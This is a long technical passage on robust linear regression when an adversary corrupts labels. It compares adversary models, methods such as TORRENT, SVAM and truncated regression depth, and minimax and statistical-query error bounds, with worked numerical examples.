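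On the Boston housing data, a standard house-price dataset used here with 11 features, least squares found eight coefficients significant at the 5% level and the robust method found six. After the researchers added large errors to about 10% of the prices, the robust method still found four: crime rate, pupil–teacher ratio, access to highways and number of rooms.

The guarantee fails if corruption can depend on the features. The same paper gives one example with a true slope of 0 and no corruption, and another with a true slope of 0.07 and 40% of the labels corrupted. The data have exactly the same distribution in both examples, so an interval that allows for either case must contain both slopes, however many data points there are. Replacing labels blindly also breaks the guarantee. With enough data, the method's interval narrows around a wrong value and excludes the true coefficient.

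## The partially adaptive adversary: positions fixed in advance, labels chosen with full knowledge

The partially adaptive adversary chooses its labels after seeing all the data, and the consistency results for added corruption fail when corrupted labels can depend on the features. However, it must fix the positions it corrupts before seeing the data, so after a shuffle they are a random sample. This restriction is enough for a learner to recover w* from noiseless data at any corruption rate below one half. With noisy labels and a small α, the error still tends to zero, but extremely slowly.

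### The limit of one half

Suppose the adversary controls half of the positions, a set S. In one case the true model is w₁, and the adversary replaces the labels in S with the predictions of w₂. In the other case the true model is w₂, and the adversary controls the other half of the positions and replaces the labels there with the predictions of w₁. In both cases the labels follow w₂ on S and w₁ everywhere else, so a learner has to return the same estimate. Its error in at least one case is therefore at least half the distance between w₁ and w₂, which can be arbitrarily large. If the clean labels are noisy, the adversary adds fresh Gaussian noise to the predictions it writes, so the data have the same distribution in both cases.

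Bhatia and colleagues make this argument about an adversary that chooses which positions to corrupt, but the argument does not depend on that choice. Returning both candidates is not easy either. Chen, Koehler and colleagues (2020) point out in *Online and Distribution-Free Robustness* that even finding the two models in such a half-and-half mixture is computationally hard when the features can be arbitrary.

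When the corrupted fraction α is below one half, noiseless data with Gaussian features determine w*. The true model fits at least (1 − α)n labels. A false candidate fits at most the αn corrupted labels and d − 1 clean ones. This is because it agrees with w* only at points orthogonal to their difference, and at most d − 1 Gaussian points lie on any one hyperplane through the origin. So w* fits the most labels when (1 − 2α)n exceeds d − 1. With 10 features and 49% corruption, about 450 points are enough. Searching for the candidate that fits the most labels is impractical when d is large, but least absolute deviations also works up to the limit of one half and needs only linear programming.

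### Reweighting with a shrinking variance

SVAM, the method of Mukhoty and colleagues, is a faster alternative with a lower proven limit. For least squares it works as follows.

1. Start from any estimate ŵ and a small positive number β.
2. Give each point the weight s_i = exp(−β(y_i − ⟨ŵ, x_i⟩)²/2).
3. Refit by weighted least squares, minimising Σ s_i(y_i − ⟨w, x_i⟩)².
4. Multiply β by a fixed factor greater than 1 and return to step 2.

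Up to a constant, the weight is the likelihood of the label under a Gaussian centred on the current prediction, with variance 1/β. While the variance is large, all points have similar weights. As it shrinks, points far from the fit lose their influence.

Four points have x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and a true slope of 2, and the adversary sets the label at x = 2 to −2 to support a rival slope of −1. The algorithm starts at the rival slope with β = 0.01 and multiplies β by 10 after each round. The first refit gives a slope of 1.36, the second gives 1.82, and the third is within a ten-millionth of 2. If β starts at 1 instead, the corrupted record has weight 1 and the others have weights of at most 0.011, so the first refit gives −0.99 and the method stays near the rival slope. The theorem does not cover the second start because it requires β times the squared initial error to be at most 1, and that product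 is 9, compared with 0.09 in the first run.

Near w*, a label that is off by b affects the fit in proportion to b·exp(−βb²/2). This expression peaks at about 0.61/√β, when b = 1/√β, and then falls toward zero, so a very large corruption has practically no effect. The adversary chooses its labels only once, while β keeps growing, so on noiseless data a label that misleads the fit in one round has almost no weight a few rounds later.

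The proof tracks a bound on the error that is proportional to 1/√β. Without noise, each refit multiplies this bound by at most about 4.4α/(1 − α), which is 0.49 at α = 0.1 and reaches 1 just below α = 0.19. As long as the factor is below 1, β can grow and the next round can begin. This is where the guarantee of exact recovery for α up to 0.18 comes from. The proof uses the fact that the positions are blind when it bounds the spread of the features at the corrupted points, since a set fixed in advance looks like any other part of the data. (Against a fully adaptive adversary, the guaranteed rate is only 0.36%.)

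With noise, β can't grow forever, because the weights would eventually start to favour clean points whose noise happens to match the current fit. The proof lets β grow to a limit of order 1/σ² times the smaller of α^(−2/3) and √(n/(d log n)). After about log n rounds the error is then at most of order

σ · max(α^(1/3), (d log n/n)^(1/4)).

This guarantee is weak. Ignoring constants, it is never below 0.46σ at α = 0.1, or 0.1σ at α = 0.001, while the corresponding terms for least absolute deviations are 0.1σ and 0.001σ. Much of the difference may come from the proof, but the noiseless experiments can't show whether it does.

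The experiments suggest that the 18% limit comes from the proof, not the method. Mukhoty and colleagues raised the corruption rate to 40%, with 1,000 points and 10 features, and report that SVAM tolerates large fractions of corrupted labels. SVAM sometimes took half as long as hard thresholding. Versions with a fixed β did worse at every value of β they tried. The user still has to choose the starting β and the growth factor, and the data held out for tuning them also contain corrupted labels. Mukhoty and colleagues therefore discard the fraction α of held-out points with the largest errors, and tune α along with the other two.

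### Why large features restore consistency

For noisy data, the best results come from a slightly different model, the uniform-rate contamination of Diakonikolas and colleagues. Each point has standard Gaussian features. With probability 1 − α its label is clean, and otherwise the label comes from a distribution that the adversary has chosen for points with those features. For α below a small constant, the minimax rate is

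σ(√(d/n) + α/√log(nα²/d + e)).

The number e ≈ 2.718 only keeps the logarithm from falling below 1. When α is smaller than √(d/n), the first term dominates and the rate is the same as in Huber's model. For larger α, the second term is smaller than Huber's σα and tends to zero as n/d grows.

A single feature is enough to show where the logarithm comes from. Among points where x is close to some value z, the clean labels are centred on w*z, and the adversary controls a fraction α of the labels. At α = 0.1 it can shift their median by about 0.14σ, whatever z is. The learner divides by z to get a slope, so the error is 0.28σ at z = 0.5 but 0.05σ at z = 3. The same reasoning works for any α below 1/2, because the shift in the median stays finite (0.97σ at α = 0.4), although the theorem covers only small α.

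The estimator discards all points with |x| below a cut-off t and runs least absolute deviations on the rest. Robust statistics usually trims extreme points instead, and relying on them is safe here only because the adversary can't change the features. A higher cut-off reduces the harm from corruption but leaves fewer points. Diakonikolas and colleagues balance the two with t = √(½ log(nα² + e)).

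With a million points and α = 0.1, this cut-off is 2.15, and only about 32,000 points lie beyond it. Discarding the other 97% of the data halves the largest shift the adversary can cause, from 0.11σ to 0.055σ. The random error rises from about 0.0014σ to 0.003σ, a much smaller change.

The table compares this rate at α = 0.1 with the rates for the oblivious adversary and Huber's model, again leaving out constants.

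| Contamination | n/d = 10^4 | n/d = 10^8 |
|---|---|---|
| Oblivious, amounts added | 0.011σ | 0.00011σ |
| Uniform-rate | 0.056σ | 0.027σ |
| Huber (features and labels) | 0.11σ | 0.1001σ |

Under uniform-rate contamination, ten thousand times more data only halves the error. Reducing the error to 0.01σ would require an n/d of about 3 × 10^45. For Gaussian features, consistency is therefore mostly of theoretical interest, and the practical gain over Huber's model is a factor of two to four.

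The error falls faster with n when the features have heavier tails. If the density of every one-dimensional projection falls off as exp(−|t|^γ/2), the second term becomes σα/(log(nα²/d + e))^(1/γ). Gaussian features have γ = 2. Double-exponential features have γ = 1, and the two uniform-rate entries in the table become 0.032σ and 0.0073σ. The tails don't affect the rate in Huber's model or when there is no contamination. A feature equal to ±1 has no large values to help the estimator, and the adversary's shift of 0.14σ at α = 0.1 remains however large n is.

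### Several features: truncated regression depth

With many features, keeping the longest feature vectors doesn't work, because all the vectors have nearly the same length. With 100 Gaussian features, more than 99% of the vectors have a length between 8 and 12. Their projections on a given direction do vary, but a point with a small projection on one direction may have a large projection on another.

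Diakonikolas and colleagues therefore modify regression depth, the method that Gao used for Huber's model. They compute a candidate's score in a direction v as before, except that a point can count only if |⟨v, x⟩| is at least t.

At α = 0.1 and n/d = 10^8, the recommended cut-off is 1.86, and about 6.3% of the points lie beyond it in any one direction. On clean data the true model scores about half of this, 3.1%, in every direction. Under uniform-rate contamination, only a tenth of the points beyond the cut-off have corrupted labels, so the adversary can change the score by at most 0.63 percentage points. In Huber's model, the adversary could place all its outliers beyond the cut-off and change the score by 10 percentage points, which is more than the 3.1% score itself.

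Moving the candidate a distance δ away from w* lowers its score in the worst direction by a fraction of order δt/σ. The adversary can hide a drop of order α, so it can cause an error of order σα/t. The cut-off grows like the square root of log(nα²/d), which gives the rate above. A learner who doesn't know α can choose the cut-off from the data and get the same rate.

### Why no estimator does better

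The lower bound applies the two-model argument separately at each feature vector. At a given x, the predictions of models w₁ and w₂ differ by ⟨w₁ − w₂, x⟩. If this difference is small enough, the adversary can make the two contaminated label distributions identical, as in Huber's model, so the point gives no information about which model is true. At α = 0.1, this is possible wherever the predictions differ by less than about 0.28σ.

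For two models 0.1σ apart, this covers all but about 0.5% of points, those whose projection on the unit vector along w₁ − w₂ exceeds 2.8 in absolute value. For models 0.05σ apart, the threshold is 5.6, and only about one point in 40 million exceeds it. Halving the error therefore requires far more data, which is why the rate contains a logarithm.

The d in the formula requires an argument with more than two models. Diakonikolas and colleagues use at least 2^d models that point in different directions, and the learner needs about d times as much information to tell them all apart. But the adversary doesn't need a higher corruption rate, because the rate needed to make many Gaussian distributions look alike depends on the gap between the largest and smallest means, not on the number of distributions.

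This result corrected a lower bound of order σα that Chinot had published for the same model in 2020. That bound would have meant that clean features bring no gain. Diakonikolas and colleagues found that its proof used data with altered features, so the bound did not apply to this model.

### Fast algorithms appear to be stuck at σα

The improved estimator is easy to compute in one dimension. In d dimensions, the learner has to examine the tail in every direction, and the number of directions grows exponentially with d. This is feasible with two or three features but not with 50. Least absolute deviations is fast, but its error still includes the σα term.

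A problem has an information-computation gap when the data contain enough information to solve it but nobody knows a fast algorithm. *Algorithms for adaptive and heteroskedastic linear regression at the computational threshold* (2026) remarks that such a gap may only reflect "researchers' ignorance and/or laziness". Proving that a whole class of algorithms must fail is therefore useful, even if the class doesn't include every algorithm.

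The most common such class is the statistical query algorithms from the oblivious case, which use only averages of bounded quantities, such as the share of points with a positive first feature and a label above 3. Each average may be off by up to a fixed tolerance τ. *High-Dimensional Gaussian Mean Estimation under Realizable Contamination* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Pittas, 2026) explains how to translate the tolerance into a number of samples and the number of queries into running time. Averaging about 1/τ² samples answers a query to within τ, so a tolerance of 0.01 corresponds to some 10,000 samples. Gradient descent belongs to this class, since each step needs only an average over the data.

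For uniform-rate contamination, Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that a statistical query algorithm with a target error of σα/k needs either a number of queries exponential in a power of d, or a tolerance so small that it corresponds to about d^(ck²) samples, where c is an unspecified constant. With unlimited computing time, about (d/α²)·e^(k²) samples would be enough. Doubling the number of features, d, doubles that sample size but multiplies d^(ck²) by 2^(ck²), which grows without limit as the target error shrinks. The bound rules out an error of smaller order than σα with a polynomial number of queries and samples, but it does not rule out a constant-factor improvement.

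The adversary in the proof hides w* in a random direction. Among points with the same label, the features are Gaussian in all directions orthogonal to w*. The adversary chooses the labels so that the mean, variance and higher moments of the features along w* also match those of a Gaussian, up to order k². A query about simple averages then gives the same answer whether or not the hidden direction exists. An algorithm can guess directions, but in high dimensions almost every guess is nearly orthogonal to w*. The alternative is to measure a very high moment, which takes extreme precision.

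The same barrier holds for tests based on low-degree polynomials of the data, another standard class. Neither result covers every polynomial-time algorithm, but together they are strong evidence that the barrier applies to all of them. The gap between the two sample sizes is superpolynomial, much wider than for the oblivious adversary, where the best known lower bounds separate them by at most a square.

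Diakonikolas, Kane and Pittas study an adversary that deletes each data point with probability at most α, which may depend on the point's value, and find a similarly large gap for estimating a Gaussian mean. But *High-dimensional estimation with missing data* (2026) reports that the large gap does not persist in linear regression with missing observations, even if the features and the label together determine what is missing. In regression, overwriting labels therefore seems to cause a computational difficulty that deleting them does not.

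### Independent draws and joint choices

The uniform-rate adversary is somewhat weaker than the partially adaptive one, because each corrupted label depends only on its own point's features. The partially adaptive adversary sees the whole sample, including the noise, before choosing its αn labels together.

Choosing the labels jointly lets the adversary exploit chance patterns in the sample. Among 1,000 points with 10 features, the clean points will by chance be less informative in some directions than in others, and their noise will already pull the estimate one way. An adversary that sees this can pick the most damaging direction for its rival model, whereas the uniform-rate adversary has to pick a direction before the sample is drawn.

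This advantage doesn't change the rate. Corrupted labels can distort truncated depth only at points whose projection exceeds the cut-off. Because the adversary fixed its positions before the features were drawn, corrupted points make up close to a fraction α of the points beyond the cut-off in every direction at once. Deviations from that fraction, measured as a share of the whole sample, are at most of order √(d/n). The rest of the proof doesn't depend on how the adversary chose the labels. Diakonikolas and colleagues state their theorem only for independent draws, but with this one change it also covers the partially adaptive adversary. Their lower bounds also carry over, because this adversary can imitate the weaker one, given a little slack in α for the random number of corruptions.

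An adversary's ability to choose corrupted labels jointly matters for proofs that split the data into batches. If the data points are independent, a fresh batch is independent of an estimate fitted to earlier batches. A partially adaptive adversary can break this independence by choosing the labels in one batch based on the noise in another. A guarantee proved by splitting the data under uniform-rate contamination therefore doesn't automatically hold under joint corruption.

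In the offline model of Chen and colleagues, the features are arbitrary fixed vectors of length at most 1, and a coin flip with probability α decides whether each label is corrupted. The adversary may choose the corrupted labels jointly, with knowledge of everything else, including the noise and all the coin flips. For any α below 1/2, a polynomial-time algorithm achieves a typical prediction error on the given points of order σα√log(1/α), plus terms that vanish as n grows. They measure the error in predictions because arbitrary features may not determine w*. For example, if two coordinates of the feature vectors are always equal, only the sum of their coefficients affects the predictions.

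### Corruption one label at a time

Sometimes labels arrive one by one, and the learner has to predict each of them in advance. Chen and colleagues define a version of the problem for this case, which they call Huber-contaminated online regression although the adversary's corruption affects only labels. Each round has four steps:

1. Someone chooses the features x_t, possibly in response to everything that has happened so far.
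2. The learner predicts the label.
3. A coin flip with probability α decides whether the round is corrupted.
4. The learner sees the clean label, or, in a corrupted round, any value the adversary likes.

When the adversary chooses a label, it knows x_t and the history but not the future, so in this respect it is weaker than the partially adaptive adversary. But it may also choose the features, and may base them on the learner's earlier predictions.

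The learner's loss is the sum over T rounds of the squared difference between its prediction and ⟨w*, x_t⟩. Chen and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm whose loss, for any fixed α below 1/2, is at most of order σ²α² log(1/α)·T, plus terms that grow more slowly than T. At α = 0.1 and for large T, the typical error per round is therefore at most about 0.15σ, ignoring constants.

The error can't fall to zero. If the single feature equals 1 in every round, each uncorrupted label is w* plus noise, so the learner has to estimate the mean of a contaminated Gaussian, and no method can do that with an error below order σα. Gaussian features avoid this limit because they are occasionally very large.

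Least absolute deviations does well on Gaussian features but can fail badly here, even when all the data are available at once. Suppose that σ = 1 and clean predictions can be as large as R. Nearly all points have x = 1/R, and a fraction of about α/R have x = −1. The adversary corrupts some of the common points, which together carry about as much weight in the sum of absolute errors as all the rare points, so the estimated slope can be off by order αR. This shifts the predictions by only about α at the common points but by about αR at the rare ones, so the average squared error is of order (α/R)(αR)² = α³R. With α = 0.1 and R = 1,000 this is about 1, compared with 0.023 for the bound of Chen and colleagues. They prove that every method based on minimising a convex loss, including Huber regression, has the same weakness.

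Chen and colleagues' method alternates between fitting a weighted least-squares regression and choosing new weights that favour points with small errors. The weights must preserve at least a fraction 1 − α of the features' spread in every direction, apart from a small allowance. This stops the algorithm from discarding the few points that carry information about some direction. The method works for α below 1/3. At 1/3, if the corrupted labels follow a different model, it can get stuck on a set made up of all the corrupted points and a random half of the clean ones. For rates between 1/3 and 1/2, Chen and colleagues use a slower method that solves a larger convex problem.

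To predict online, the learner keeps using one coefficient vector and periodically runs the offline method on the most recent rounds. If the vector and the offline method give similar predictions for those rounds, the learner keeps the vector. If they differ, the learner can rule out a region of possible values for w*, and it moves to a new vector outside that region. The number of such moves is limited, so they add little to the loss over many rounds.

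The condition on the weights is justified only because the corrupted rounds are chosen by coin flips. The clean rounds are therefore a random subset and keep about a fraction 1 − α of the spread in every direction. An adversary that chose the rounds could corrupt every point that carries information about one direction.

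## The fully adaptive adversary: choosing which labels to corrupt

The fully adaptive adversary can corrupt the label of every point that carries information about some direction, provided there are at most αn such points. A robust method must therefore tolerate the corruption of any αn labels, including the most useful ones. On noiseless data, some methods recover w* exactly for a constant α. If the clean labels are noisy, an error of order σα remains however much data the learner has.

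### Fit, discard, refit

TORRENT, the hard-thresholding method that Bhatia and colleagues introduced in 2015, turns Legendre's advice about large errors into an algorithm. The user sets a discard rate β, which has to be at least α. The simplest version then repeats two steps:

1. Fit least squares to the points currently kept. (In the first round, these are all n points.)
2. Compute every point's residual from the new fit, and keep the (1 − β)n points with the smallest absolute residuals.

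The method stops when it fits the kept points almost exactly. It checks all n points each time it runs Step 2, so a clean point it discards in one round can return in the next.

The ten points x = 1, −2, 3, …, 9, −10 again have a true slope of 2, and the adversary replaces the labels it corrupts with ones that follow a slope of −1. If it corrupts the labels at x = 9 and x = −10, the first fit has a slope of 0.59. The two corrupted points miss this line by 14.3 and 15.9, while no clean point misses it by more than 11.3. With β = 0.2, TORRENT discards exactly the two corrupted points, and the second fit recovers the true slope of 2.

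If the adversary also corrupts −8 and β is set to 0.3, the first slope is 0.09, and the clean point at 7 has the largest residual. TORRENT discards the points at 7, −6 and −10, two of which are clean. The next two slopes are −0.18 and −0.67, and the method stays at −0.67. Least absolute deviations still returns a slope of 2 and fails only when the adversary corrupts a fourth point. Least squares weighs points by x², while least absolute deviations weighs them by |x|, and the three corrupted points account for 64% of the total of x² but only 49% of the total of |x|.

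Solving a least-squares problem in every round is slow when d is large, so Bhatia and colleagues also give a version that takes one gradient step per round, and a hybrid that takes gradient steps until the set of kept points stabilises. With 50,000 features and 40% corruption, the hybrid was about 20 times faster than the best solver they found for the competing approach, which minimises absolute values.

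These experiments provide little evidence about the fully adaptive adversary, because Bhatia and colleagues drew both the positions and the values of the corruptions at random. In one test, a version for sparse models recovered w* with 70% of the labels corrupted. No method can do that against an adversary that knows the features, so the test's setting was much easier than the one the theorem covers.

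### A condition on every subset

The theorem uses two numbers that depend only on the features. For a set of points S and a unit vector u, consider the sum of ⟨x_i, u⟩² over S. Let Λ_β be the largest value of this sum over all directions and all sets of βn points. Let λ_(1−β) be the smallest value over all directions and all sets of (1 − β)n points. If

(1 + √2) · Λ_β / λ_(1−β) < 1,

then TORRENT recovers w* from noiseless data, whatever w* is and whichever αn labels the adversary corrupts. In words, no small set of points may matter too much in any direction compared with what remains after the adversary has done its worst.

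On the ten points with one corruption, the two numbers are 100 and 385 − 100 = 285, and the left-hand side is 0.85. TORRENT therefore withstands any single corrupted label. With two corruptions, the left-hand side is 2.1, so the theorem no longer applies, although the method succeeded above.

The condition only needs to hold after some linear rescaling of the features, and the algorithm does not need this rescaling as input. Features that are strongly correlated or on very different scales therefore do not weaken the guarantee.

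TORRENT's theorem assumes a fully adaptive adversary, although its experiments use oblivious corruption. Liu and Novikov (2024), in *Robust Sparse Regression with Non-Isotropic Designs*, correctly list it among results on adaptive adversaries, while Diakonikolas and colleagues list it among results on oblivious corruption.

### Why the surviving corruption shrinks

The proof tracks the total size of the corruptions on the points that TORRENT keeps. Let b_t be the vector of these corruptions in round t, and let q = Λ_β/λ_(1−β).

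The refitting step gives

ŵ − w* = C⁻¹ Σ b_i x_i,

where the sum runs over the kept points and C is the sum of x_i x_iᵀ over the same points. Corruptions on discarded points have dropped out. At most βn terms of the sum are non-zero, so its length is at most √Λ_β·‖b_t‖, and dividing by C shrinks it by a factor of at least λ_(1−β). If little corruption survives, the fit is close to w*.

The selection step then limits how much corruption can survive next time. There are at least (1 − β)n clean points, and the kept points have the smallest residuals, so their squared residuals sum to no more than those of the clean points. Clean points that TORRENT keeps appear on both sides and cancel. Corrupted points can therefore stay only if their squared residuals sum to no more than those of the clean points that they displaced. Those clean residuals are small, because without noise they come entirely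 from the error in ŵ. Combining the two steps gives

‖b_(t+1)‖² ≤ q²‖b_t‖² + 2q‖b_t‖‖b_(t+1)‖,

and solving this quadratic inequality gives ‖b_(t+1)‖ ≤ (1 + √2)q‖b_t‖. The condition in the theorem says that this factor is below 1. A corrupted point may survive many rounds, but only if its corruption is small enough to be nearly harmless.

For Gaussian features, Bhatia and colleagues prove that the factor is below 0.9 with high probability when α ≤ β < 1/65 (about 1.5%) and n is at least a constant times d. The error bound then shrinks a thousandfold within 66 rounds.

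The figure of 1/65 is conservative. When n is much larger than d, Λ_β/n approaches the share of the variance that comes from the largest βn projections, and λ_(1−β)/n approaches the rest. The condition then requires this share to be below 1/(2 + √2), or 29%, which holds for β up to about 5.4%. The method can also work at higher rates. Suppose there is one Gaussian feature, β equals α, and the adversary uses a rival model to label the heaviest points. TORRENT still finds w* at the second fit for any α below about 12.4%, the rate at which the heaviest points account for half the variance, because every corrupted point then has a larger residual than every clean one after the first fit.

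### The cost of covering every position set

A proof against the fully adaptive adversary usually starts with one fixed set of positions and extends the result to all of them with a union bound. This bound says that the chance of at least one bad event is no larger than the sum of their separate chances. The number of sets of αn points grows like e^(hn), where

h = −α ln α − (1 − α) ln(1 − α).

At α = 0.01, h is 0.056. With 10,000 points there are about 10^242 sets, so each set's chance of failure must be below 1 in 10^242.

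To see what this costs, take Gaussian features and ask how much of the variance in one direction 1% of the points can hold. A fixed 1% holds about 1%. By the standard tail bound for sums of squares, the chance that it holds m% or more is at most

exp(−(n/200)(m − 1 − ln m)).

This is smaller than e^(−0.056n) once m − 1 − ln m exceeds 11.2, which happens at m ≈ 15. So, with high probability, no 1% of the points hold more than about 15% of the variance. (Covering all directions as well adds a term of order d to the exponent, which doesn't matter when n is much larger than d.)

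The heaviest 1% of Gaussian points account for 8.5% of the total. The union bound overstates this share by a factor of less than two, because it adds up the probabilities for sets that overlap almost completely. Most of the increase from 1% to 15% therefore comes from the adversary's ability to choose which labels to corrupt.

Mukhoty and colleagues lose much more at this step. Their analysis of SVAM, the method that reweights points with a shrinking variance, needs two facts. The corrupted points must not hold much more than their share of the variance, and the clean points must keep enough weight in every direction. For positions that the adversary fixes in advance, both hold almost exactly when n is large, and the proof only needs α/(1 − α) to be at most 1/4.38, which gave the limit of 0.18. For chosen positions, the proof allows the corrupted points to hold M times their share, where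 M = 1 + 3.01e√(6 ln(e/α)). It also lets the clean points lose a fraction ζ = √(α ln(e/α)) of their weight, which no longer vanishes as n grows. The requirement becomes

αM / ((1 − α)(1 − ζ)) ≤ 1/4.38.

At α = 0.0036, M is about 53 and ζ is about 0.15. The left-hand side is then 0.225 and the right-hand side 0.228, so this is roughly the largest rate for which the argument works.

For Gaussian features, the heaviest 0.36% of the points hold only about 10 times their share, not 53. Replacing M with the exact Gaussian value, and changing nothing else, would raise the guaranteed rate to about 2%. The looseness of M therefore accounts for a factor of nearly six in the fifty-fold drop from 18% to 0.36%. Mukhoty and colleagues state their bound for a wider class of features, which partly explains why M is loose.

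### Which limits belong to the problem

On noiseless data, letting the adversary choose which labels to corrupt does not lower the corruption rate that a learner with unlimited computing time can tolerate. The counting argument for the limit of one half does not depend on the positions being fixed in advance, so it also holds against the fully adaptive adversary.

| Noiseless data, Gaussian features, fully adaptive adversary | Corruption rate |
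|---|---|
| Proved guarantee for SVAM | 0.36% |
| Proved guarantee for TORRENT | 1.5% |
| Exact limit of least absolute deviations | 23.9% |
| Limit for any method | 50% |

Better proofs could raise the first two figures. The third is a limit of the estimator itself, because an attack defeats it above 23.9%. A different estimator can tolerate more corruption than that, but no estimator can exceed the last figure.

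The first two are far too pessimistic as estimates of how much corruption these methods tolerate. They are also of little use for judging which method is better, because they depend heavily on how carefully someone bounded the worst subset.

### Why noise rules out consistency

When labels are noisy, letting the adversary choose which ones to corrupt changes what any learner can achieve. An adversary that must corrupt the same share of labels at every feature value can't hide the true model at points with large projections. These points are rare, so an adversary that can choose where to corrupt labels needs only a small part of its budget to hide the model there.

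Diakonikolas and colleagues describe the fully adaptive adversary with varying-rate contamination. A point with features x has a corrupted label with probability α(x), and only the average of α(x) has to equal α. The corrupted label may also depend on x.

The two-model argument shows how the adversary should spend its budget. Place w₁ and w₂ a distance δ apart, and let z be the projection of x on the direction from one to the other. The predictions differ by δ|z|, and the total variation distance between the two distributions of clean labels at x is at most δ|z|/(σ√(2π)). A corruption rate of that size is enough to make the contaminated labels look the same under both models. The adversary therefore sets

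α(x) = δ|z| / (σ√(2π)),

so that the rate rises in proportion to the projection. The mean of |z| is √(2/π), which makes the average rate δ/(πσ). With a budget of α, this works for two models πσα apart.

At every feature value, the data now have the same distribution whichever model is true. For at least one of the models, any estimate is off by πσα/2 or more, and a larger sample doesn't help. At α = 0.1, the models are 0.31σ apart and the error is at least 0.16σ. The adversary corrupts 12.5% of the labels where |z| = 1 and 37.5% where |z| = 3. It pays for the second group with what it saves near z = 0, where the two models agree anyway. (The formula exceeds 1 when |z| is above 8, but such points practically never occur.)

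The argument explains the σα term in the minimax rate for varying-rate contamination, σ(√(d/n) + α). Ignoring constants, this rate is 0.11σ at α = 0.1 and n/d = 10^4, and 0.1001σ at n/d = 10^8. Letting the corruption rate vary therefore removes the whole advantage of clean features, which cut these errors by a factor of two to four under uniform-rate contamination.

Full adaptivity also makes the estimator behind that gain dangerous. In the earlier example with a million points and α = 0.1, it keeps only the roughly 32,000 points with the largest features. A fully adaptive adversary may corrupt 100,000 labels, so it can replace all 32,000 of those points' labels with labels from a rival model. The estimator will then return that model, however far it is from w*. The user therefore has to be confident that corruption doesn't concentrate on extreme feature values before relying on them.

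Diakonikolas and colleagues also showed which parts of Chinot's incorrect lower bound still hold. Its proof altered the features, but only within fixed limits of the clean distribution, and σ(√(d/n) + α) is the minimax rate when outliers can distort the features in this limited way. Chinot's wider claim, that clean features give no advantage against an adversary who may corrupt any αn labels, also holds for linear regression. It follows from the bound for varying-rate contamination, which leaves the features clean.

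### Estimators that come close to the limit

Dalalyan and Thompson's 2019 bound for penalised Huber regression matches this rate up to logarithmic factors, one of which grows with n. Liu and Novikov cite a 2023 result by Thompson for the same kind of estimator. Its contamination term is σα log(1/α), so that part of the bound no longer gets worse as n grows.

TORRENT's guarantee is much weaker here. With noisy labels, Bhatia and colleagues prove an error bound of order σ, which doesn't shrink as n grows or as α falls. Their proof adds up the absolute values of the noise, so positive and negative values don't cancel. If α and β are both zero, TORRENT is ordinary least squares and its error is of order σ√(d/n), so the bound can be very loose.

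With one feature, we can calculate exactly how much error the adversary can cause in two simple estimators. Least absolute deviations treats each point as evidence that the slope is too high or too low, weighted by |x_i|. The median of the ratios y_i/x_i uses the same evidence but weights all points equally. The table gives the largest error the adversary can cause with a Gaussian feature, unlimited data and α = 0.1.

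| How the adversary picks positions | Least absolute deviations | Median of y_i/x_i |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.11σ | 0.18σ |
| By the features | 0.49σ | 0.21σ |
| By the features and the noise | 0.59σ | 0.32σ |

Least absolute deviations does better than the median of the ratios when the corrupted positions are random, since points with a large |x| are more informative and deserve more weight. This weighting becomes a weakness when the adversary chooses the positions, because the heaviest 10% of the points carry 26% of the total weight. For small α, the heaviest αn points carry a share of order α√log(1/α), and the estimator's error has the same extra √log(1/α) factor, which the median avoids. In the last row, the adversary moves a tenth of the ratios from below w* to far above it, so the median ends up at the original 60th percentile.

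Regression depth, which Gao used for Huber's model, extends this median to several features. Overwriting αn labels changes the score of any candidate in any direction by at most α, whichever labels the adversary chooses. The depth estimator therefore achieves σ(√(d/n) + α) against the fully adaptive adversary, with no logarithmic factor, and the proof needs no union bound over position sets. The estimator is impractical when d is large. Huber regression runs quickly, which seems to justify the extra logarithmic factor in its error.

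### Blind and informed corruption in the same data

A data set can suffer from both kinds of corruption. For example, most of its labels might come from poor sensors while an attacker edits a few chosen records. Liu and Novikov study this combination for sparse models, where only k of the d coefficients are non-zero. An oblivious adversary first picks the errors in all the labels without seeing the features. At least 1% of these errors must be no larger than σ, and the rest can be anything. An adaptive adversary then sees everything and replaces a small fraction α of the records, including their features.

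Oblivious and adaptive corruption make each other worse. An oblivious adversary that controls 90% of the labels can make all the errors look like Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 10σ. The two-model argument then applies with 10σ in place of σ, so 1% adaptive corruption forces an error of at least 0.16σ, as much as 10% would without the oblivious adversary. The adaptive fraction also has to stay below the fraction of usable labels, or the adaptive adversary could overwrite all of them.

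Liu and Novikov first reduce the influence of points whose features look suspicious, then run a weighted Huber regression with a penalty that favours sparse models. They prove two guarantees for polynomial-time algorithms when the covariance of the features is unknown but not too uneven:

- an error of order σ√α from about k² log d/α samples, for features that may have quite heavy tails,
- an error of order σα^(3/4) from about k⁴ log d/α³ samples, for Gaussian features and some others.

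Both exponents reflect how strongly αn corrupted points can pull the estimate. The Huber loss caps the effect of each residual, so the points' total pull in a given direction is at most the sum of their absolute projections onto it. For features with variance 1, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits this sum to √α·n, and a bound on the fourth moment lowers the limit to order α^(3/4)·n. For Gaussian features at α = 0.01, the two limits are 0.1n and about 0.042n, while the 1% of points with the largest absolute projections have a sum of about 0.029n.

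The smaller error takes far more data. With k = 10 and α = 0.01, the first guarantee needs about 10^4·log d samples and the second about 10^10·log d, ignoring constants, while the error falls only from 0.1σ to 0.03σ. Liu and Novikov also give statistical query lower bounds, which suggest that no efficient algorithm can get an error below σ√α with many fewer than k⁴ samples.

### When the adversary can change features too

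Recent work on fully adaptive corruption of whole records mostly studies how many samples and how much computing time are needed. In *On efficient robust regression with subquadratic samples*, Adil, Błasiok and colleagues (2026) consider Gaussian features with an unknown covariance. Let κ be the condition number of the covariance, which is the ratio of the features' largest variance in any direction to their smallest. If ακ is below a small constant, their algorithm achieves a prediction error of order σ√(ακ) from about d/α⁴ samples. When κ is moderate, the algorithm's running time is nearly proportional to the size of the data.

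An earlier fast algorithm with the same error needed about d²/α³ samples, so the new one needs fewer samples only when d is larger than 1/α, or more than 100 features at α = 0.01. With α = 0.01 and κ = 4, both have an error of about 0.2σ. Slower polynomial-time methods reach an error of σα log(1/α) for any κ, or about 0.05σ at the same α, but they need about d²/α² samples.

Adil and colleagues give evidence that this trade-off is unavoidable. They prove that an efficient statistical query algorithm can't improve on σ√(ακ) unless it makes a query that takes about d² samples to answer, ignoring factors that depend on α and κ. Their second lower bound suggests that when ακ is large, an efficient algorithm with too few samples may do little better than always guessing w = 0.

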